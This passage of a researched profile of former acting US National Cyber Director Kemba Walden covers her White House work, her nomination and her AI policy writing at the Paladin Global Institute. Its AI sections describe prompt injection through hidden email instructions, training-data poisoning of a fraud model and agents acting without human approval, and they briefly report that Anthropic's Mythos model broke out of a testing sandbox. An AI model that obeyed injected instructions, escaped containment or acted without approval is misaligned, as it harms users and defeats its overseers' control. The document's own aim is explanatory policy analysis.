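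Walden has a stronger claim to credit for the implementation plan than for the strategy itself. At an August 2023 event, transcribed in FDD's *Assessing America's 2023 Cyber Resiliency* (2023), King said people ought to recognize her work in developing the plan. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, told HSToday's *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan Released Detailing Dozens of Agency Initiatives* that she had done "a great job leading this work". Her friends and colleagues told the Washington Post that she had shepherded the plan in six weeks. Those six weeks can only be part of the time it took, because she told Congress on March 23, sixteen weeks before publication, that an interagency group had already started on it.

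In June, before the plan came out, Walden and the White House budget director jointly issued the budget guidance, telling all federal agencies to align their fiscal year 2025 cybersecurity spending with the strategy's priorities. Issuing it was one of the more practical things ONCD could do. It couldn't order a department to replace an old computer system, but it could work with OMB on whether the president's budget request included money for a new one.

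The work continued after Walden left. In May 2024 the White House published its *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan Version 2* (2024), which contains 100 initiatives. The second Trump administration kept ONCD but issued its own strategy, which NIPP's *Proceedings April 2026* (2026) dates to March 2026. The new strategy has six pillars, according to Wong's *Statement responding to the Trump administration's new National Cybersecurity Strategy*.

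### The workforce strategy

ONCD published the National Cyber Workforce and Education Strategy on July 31, 2023. It aimed to teach basic cyber skills to all Americans, improve cyber education, expand the national cyber workforce and strengthen the federal one. Nakashima and Starks credit Walden with leading it. It was probably the ONCD work closest to her own interests, since she wanted employers to stop excluding people who, like her, came from other fields.

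She told the House subcommittee that some entry-level jobs might not need a four-year degree, and suggested looking to community colleges and to people who had learned digital skills elsewhere. Mace said that many of these federal jobs had four times as many workers over 60 as under 30. Walden admitted that the government could not match private salaries, but said it could offer a sense of mission. She was also working with its personnel office on a proposal for more flexible pay.

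In August 2023 she began a tour to promote the strategy. At the first stop, in Las Vegas, the White House announced commitments from partner organizations to fill cyber jobs.

### Why the White House did not nominate her

Inglis gave the White House a list of recommended successors and later endorsed Walden publicly. In May 2023, King, an independent, and Gallagher, a Republican, urged President Biden to nominate her and predicted a "swift confirmation". Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, sent a similar letter signed by 31 colleagues. The Congressional Black Caucus also supported her.

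Three weeks after sending his letter, King told Axios that he had heard nothing back and was "really puzzled". He suspected some reluctance inside the administration about the post itself. Axios noted that the fight over the federal debt ceiling might also have slowed things down.

The Record, a cybersecurity news site, first reported that the White House would not nominate Walden. In July, Nakashima and Starks reported, citing four unnamed people, that the reason was personal debt, which would make her difficult to confirm. One of the four said Walden had learned this five weeks earlier, which would have been in early June. She told the Washington Post on July 14 that she had recently withdrawn from consideration, and declined to say more. ONCD confirmed her withdrawal on July 17 and said she would stay on as acting director.

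The White House praised her work but declined to comment on why she was not nominated. An official, speaking only in general terms, said vetting helps assess whether a candidate has problems that would be disqualifying in the Senate.

The decision surprised people who knew the process. A lawyer who specializes in vetting, also unnamed, had never heard of a candidate being passed over for debt, and thought it would be very unusual if Walden was paying hers or had not defaulted. A friend told the Post that she paid her bills. She already held a security clearance, which involves a check for unusually high debt because it could expose a person to blackmail. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, said in IT Brew's *Kemba Walden won't get permanent national cyber director role* that the reported reasons "make no sense to me".

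Debt was plausibly the reason the White House gave her. Several people told reporters so, and it fits what the official said about vetting. It is much less clear that debt would have stopped her in the Senate. Shakil and Pitas, reporting for Reuters, point out that Democrats had a narrow majority and that the administration had withdrawn several nominees since March, so it had some reason for caution. Her best-known supporters in Congress were also mostly in the House, which has no vote on nominations. Still, two of the people most involved in creating the office, one of them a senator, expected her to be confirmed quickly.

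On July 25, Biden nominated Harry Coker, a former senior official at the CIA and the National Security Agency. King's suspicion about the post may explain some of the delay, but by then the White House clearly intended to fill it.

### When she left, and who followed

Walden stayed for almost four more months. Matishak reported in *The United States has a new cyber czar* that her last day was November 17, 2023, when Drenan Dudley, ONCD's deputy director for strategy and budget, took over as acting director. The Senate confirmed Coker on December 12 by 59 votes to 40. The White House's *ONCD Welcomes Mr. Harry Coker, Jr. as Next National Cyber Director* (2023) quotes Dudley as acting director that day. Coker took office on December 15.

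Coker served until January 2025. Sean Cairncross, Trump's first choice for the post, held it from August 2025 to November 2026. Starks (2026) reports in *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also became acting national cyber director on November 23, 2026, and that Trump planned to nominate Kirsten Davies, formerly the Defense Department's chief information officer.

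## What has she done since leaving government?

In January 2024, about two months after she left the White House, Walden became the first president of the Paladin Global Institute. She has written mostly about AI since then, though she has also kept arguing for simpler cybersecurity rules.

### The institute and its owner

Paladin Capital Group, a venture capital firm, set up the institute as a subsidiary for research and advocacy on protecting critical infrastructure from cyber and AI threats. Paladin wanted it to be a "global convening force" that would bring companies and governments together, according to The Record's *Kemba Walden to helm new Paladin cyber research and advocacy institute*. In remarks that Paladin Capital Group (2025) published, Walden said the firm's founder recruited her by appealing to her belief that cyber risk is everyone's problem and that some organizations have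 more resources to reduce it. He suggested that she come and "bring private capital into the tech policy space".

Paladin has invested in more than 80 companies since 2008, and it looks for young firms that sell cyber, defense and other advanced technology to businesses and governments. It could profit if the government required or subsidized better security, because some of the money would go to firms like these. But start-ups find it expensive to follow many different rules, so Paladin may also have reason to want rules that are light and uniform. The institute recommends more testing and monitoring of AI and fewer conflicting laws, which fits both interests.

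That doesn't make the advice wrong, and Walden held some of the same views at ONCD, before she worked for Paladin. But some of the institute's reviewers have had ties to the firm. Chris Inglis, her former boss, and Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, were both Paladin consultants when the institute opened, and both reviewed its first AI primer.

### Her other posts

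Paladin Capital Group publishes the fullest list of Walden's other current posts. Several of the organizations confirm their part of it.

- Company board: Endgame Systems LLC, where she chairs the Government Security Committee. Paladin's biography is the only source for this one.
- Nonprofit boards: the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank; the Woods Academy, a private school; and The Cyber AB, which oversees the accreditation of the assessors who check the cybersecurity of defense contractors. The Cyber AB (2026) announced in January 2026 that she had joined for an initial four-year term.
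- Advisory groups and memberships: the Foundation for Defense of Democracies lists her as an adviser to its cyber center. She co-chairs the Aspen Institute's US cybersecurity group, belongs to the Council on Foreign Relations and a World Economic Forum cyber council, and remains a co-chair of the Ransomware Task Force, according to Aspen Digital.
- Teaching: a graduate course on information security law and compliance at Georgetown University.

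### Her call to simplify cybersecurity rules

At a Wall Street Journal event on March 18, 2025, Walden urged President Trump and Congress to continue harmonizing cyber rules, work that began under Biden. Livesay (2025) reports in *Former acting NCD Walden highlights potential action on cyber regulatory harmonization* that she wanted them to focus on removing overlapping requirements and establishing reciprocity, in which one regulator accepts another's finding that a company has complied. The government could then ensure that every sector had "similar controls for solving similar problems".

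Suppose a company runs a pipeline and a power plant, and a different regulator for each wants proof that its staff log in securely. Without reciprocity, the company pays for two audits of the same login system. If one audit satisfied both regulators, the company could spend the savings on fixing flaws.

There is some evidence of this problem. Before Walden's speech, the White House had asked companies and others about overlapping rules, and ONCD's *Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization RFI Summary* (2024) reports that many respondents said compliance was taking resources away from their security programs. Businesses of all sizes reported the problem, and some also complained about state and foreign rules. However, the companies most annoyed by regulation had the most reason to reply, and their answers can't show how much of any saving they would spend on security. Reciprocity also carries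 a risk, because if one regulator does a poor inspection, every agency that relies on it will miss the same faults.

Walden also asked Congress to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies some legal protection when they share information about threats. She said keeping these protections would help government and business be "more proactive, more offensive". She has since written about offensive operations in an Aspen Digital article that calls for agreed first principles to strengthen American strategy and avoid escalation.

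### The five layers of an AI system

In June 2025 Walden published a primer, *The AI Tech Stack*, with Devin Lynch, the institute's senior director, who had worked on implementing strategy at ONCD. It divides AI systems into five layers, much as engineers divide computer networks, so that officials and security staff can say which part of a system a risk or rule concerns.

| Layer | What it includes | Example of a threat |
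|---|---|---|
| Data | The material a model learns from and processes | An attacker plants false training data |
| Model | The algorithms and the patterns they have learned | A rival steals the model |
| Infrastructure | Chips, data centers, cloud services, energy | An intruder gets into a data center's systems |
| Application | Chatbots, search tools and other ways to use the model | Hidden instructions trick a chatbot into leaking data |
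| Governance | Laws, standards and an organization's own rules | An AI agent takes a harmful action that no human approved |

Policymakers already had a simpler description, the "AI triad" of algorithms, computing power and data, which Ben Buchanan of Georgetown University set out in 2020. Walden and Lynch keep all three as the model, infrastructure and data layers. They think the triad described AI's technical core well but no longer covers how organizations deploy AI or who is accountable for it, so they add the application and governance layers.

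The application layer is a useful addition because it covers prompt injection. An attacker can, for example, hide an instruction in an email and wait for an AI assistant to read and obey it. The attacker doesn't need to change the training data, alter the model or break into a data center, so the triad has no obvious place for this attack.

Walden and Lynch also stress that a fault in one layer can spread to the others. For example, a criminal could add false records to the data a bank uses to train a fraud-detection model, marking a certain kind of transfer as legitimate. The model would learn the pattern, and the bank's payment software would then let those transfers through. If the bank tested the model on data with the same false records, its managers might assure a regulator that everything works. To fix the problem, the bank would have to find the false records and retrain the model,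 since rewriting the payment software would not solve it.

This is why they make data the first security priority. They put models second, because models take in sensitive business information and criminals and foreign states want to steal or manipulate them. They also consider infrastructure and applications essential, but many organizations can extend their cloud providers' existing protections to these layers.

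The ranking is reasonable, although Walden and Lynch support it with argument rather than a count of actual attacks. Their remedies for the data layer are encryption, access controls and masking, which hides sensitive details. These mostly stop people from stealing or altering data that an organization already holds, and do little for a developer who collects poisoned text from the public web. *The Governance Layer*, a second primer that Paladin Global Institute published a year later, recommended tracking where data comes from, which helps with that problem. It also warned that one misconfigured AI agent could expose millions of records. That is largely an application problem, so the case for ranking applications below data and models may weaken as more organizations use agents.

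On governance, Walden and Lynch wanted to move beyond "rigid regulation". They thought industry should lead by writing shared technical standards, as it had for the internet, and that these could change with the technology. One of their examples is the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic. It is an awkward choice because the original protocol had no way to check whether those routes were correct, and false ones have repeatedly misdirected traffic.

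### Should Congress map AI before regulating it?

The second primer came out on June 9, 2026. The institute is its named author, but *Accountability and Governance Are the Foundations of Trust in AI* (Hoffman, 2026) says that Walden and Lynch led the work.

Its main advice to Congress is to "legislate for understanding first". Congress had not passed a general AI law, while legislators in all fifty states had introduced or passed AI bills in 2025. The institute proposed two steps:

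1. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would map the risks in each layer and who is responsible for them. The Justice Department would report every year on conflicts between federal and state law, and agencies would explain which layers their major new rules affect.
2. Congress would use this information to decide which rules should be national. The institute suggests federal minimum standards for models and infrastructure, with room for states to experiment at the application layer, where AI affects things like hiring and lending. Congress would override state laws only where the first step had documented a conflict.

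This order would make Congress less likely to regulate the wrong thing or cancel useful state laws by accident, but it would also take longer. Although the institute insists that Congress should not "wait on the sidelines", it sets no deadline for the mapping, and companies would keep deploying AI under a patchwork of state laws until the mapping was finished.

The institute also wants regulators to oversee AI systems while they run. A developer can update a model after release or connect it to new tools, so earlier safety tests may no longer apply to the system people are using. High-risk models would need certification before release, and afterwards their operators would have to monitor them, report serious incidents and improve the safeguards. Developers would restrict access to the most advanced systems until they had shown that these were safe. The institute warns against relying on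 "kill switches", which it thinks give false confidence.

The paper cites figures from the security firm Palo Alto Networks to show why annual reviews are too slow. In the fastest 25% of intrusions in 2025, attackers took data out within 72 minutes, compared with nearly five hours the year before. These figures are about attacks on computer networks, so they are good evidence that incidents should be reported quickly but weaker evidence for the rest of the proposal.

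The institute also wants Congress to establish CAISI in law, fund it, and have it review major AI incidents as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviews air crashes, with public findings and recommended fixes. Walden served on a similar body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members the Trump administration dismissed. A center established in law would be harder to abolish. But CAISI would also set standards, while the NTSB does not write the rules for aviation. Congress made the NTSB independent of the Transportation Department so that it could criticize regulators. If an AI system met CAISI's standards and still failed, CAISI would have to investigate its own work.

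One gap the institute wants to close concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model. It cites Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and reported distillation campaigns that used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges. The institute says no law treats distillation as a controlled transfer of technology, even though the United States restricts exports of the chips that such models run on.

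The institute overstates the law in its primer when it says that algorithms have free-speech protection under the First Amendment. It cites the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*, but that case was about how social media companies choose and arrange posts, and the justices expressly left some kinds of algorithm aside. Courts may still protect AI models in the same way, but *Moody* does not require them to.

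The institute had become noticeably more willing to support regulation since the 2025 primer. It still preferred flexible protocols and told policymakers to "do no harm", but it now also asked for certification, mandatory incident reporting and clear legal liability for those who develop, deploy and distribute AI. It admitted that similar liability schemes had failed to take hold for the internet, and blamed the internet's security problems partly on a lack of governance. The change can't simply be attributed to Walden, because she signed only the first primer, but the call for liability resembles what she defended at the White House in 2023.

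David Hoffman, a professor at Duke University, welcomed the second primer a week after it appeared. He argued that organizations should have to assess and reduce the risks they create, and be able to prove it to a regulator. Consumers can't judge whether a developer trained a model responsibly, and a small business can't audit the AI inside its accounting software. He compared AI with the trade in personal data, where brokers sold profiles that others used to target victims of domestic violence, and the Federal Trade Commission lacked the legal tools and resources to respond. He supported the plan for CAISI, citing aviation, which he said became trustworthy by learning publicly from every failure.

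Hoffman agreed that the country needs a national privacy law but was less hopeful about Congress, which he wrote "appears unable to deliver" one. That is a problem for the institute's plan, which starts with Congress. He looked to states, cities and others to develop common approaches in the meantime. Hoffman is not a fully independent judge, because he reviewed the first primer and sits on the advisory board of a cybersecurity program that Paladin helps fund, both of which he disclosed.

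### Her article on Anthropic's Mythos model

On April 23, 2026, Walden (2026) wrote in Fortune about what she thought Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, meant for critical infrastructure. Her article, *Anthropic’s ‘Mythos’ AI can hack nearly anything and we aren’t ready*, appeared after Anthropic described the model on April 7, according to ARI (2026), an AI policy group.

She wrote that Mythos could find zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's maker, write code to exploit them, and chain several exploits into one attack. She reported that its exploits worked on the first attempt 83 percent of the time, but she didn't say what it had been attacking, so the figure is little help in judging the danger to any particular water system or hospital. The University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* gives a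 better idea of the scale, reporting that Mythos found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, some in decades-old code.

Walden's main argument was that as AI makes old flaws easier to find, the organizations with the most "technical debt", meaning postponed repairs and upgrades, will be in the most danger. Private companies own most American infrastructure, while state and local agencies with little money run some of the water systems and power distribution. Large corporations can afford to modernize, but small companies and agencies often can't. She therefore called for urgent investment in these small companies and agencies, with incentives to adopt technology that can withstand AI-enabled attacks.

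The diagnosis is persuasive. She wanted partnerships between government and business to direct investment to poorly funded sectors, but she didn't say how much those sectors needed or who would pay. A venture investor expects a return, and a small town's water utility may not be able to offer one, so much of the cost would probably fall on taxpayers or customers. The author's note beside the article lists her title at the institute but not the institute's owner, a venture capital firm.

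Small operators need people as well as equipment. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that CISA, the federal agency that could help them, had lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, although its acting director planned to hire more than 300 people.

Walden also said that Mythos had broken out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, and that this was a good opportunity for companies and officials to work together on securing such systems.

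In April, Anthropic was letting only selected partners, such as Microsoft and Google, use the preview to look for flaws. In early May, soon after she wrote, the administration met the heads of Anthropic and other leading AI companies and proposed mandatory vetting of models before release, similar to the approval process for new drugs, according to the University of Maryland.

### The Atlantic Council's AI commission

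From November 2025 to June 2026, Walden co-chaired a commission on AI with Ron Ash, the chief executive of Accenture Federal Services. The Atlantic Council (2025) named executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other technology companies as commissioners, and two senators and two representatives as honorary co-chairs. At the launch, Walden said the country would get the full benefits of AI only through new alliances "across borders, industries, and sectors".

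The commission presented its report on June 1, 2026, and Walden and Ash spoke on the first panel. In Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), the commission concluded that the United States needs a long-term national strategy and that public trust is as important to it as technical progress. These are some of its main recommendations:

- The federal government should set mandatory and voluntary AI standards, with rules that depend on the level of risk, and require developers to report incidents.
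- Congress should permanently renew the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, give CISA enough staff, and replace the Cyber Safety Review Board.
- The government should train more AI specialists and make it easier for foreign ones to stay.
- Export controls on chips should hold back adversaries without driving away allies or ruining American firms.
- A national scorecard should track how the country is doing in research, talent, energy and other areas.

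The commission called its proposals "directional rather than prescriptive", and they leave hard choices open. For instance, it recommended sorting AI uses by risk but didn't say which uses belong in which group. Atlantic Council's *How the US and allies can win the AI era* (2026) says that the commission's members came from companies worth roughly a quarter of the American stock market. Many of these companies would benefit from the faster adoption of AI that the commission supported. The council says that it controls its own conclusions, whoever its donors are.

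Atlantic Council staff and contributors wrote the report, which says its findings should not be attributed to any individual commissioner. Several findings match what Walden has said elsewhere, particularly on information sharing, but she signed only the opening note. In it, she, Ash and Graham Brookie, the commission's executive director, described AI as part of the greatest technological change in human existence. They counted about eighteen new frontier models during the commission's eight months of work and wrote that models like Mythos were changing global security. They called for a new kind of partnership between government and business and warned that time to make the necessary changes was running short.
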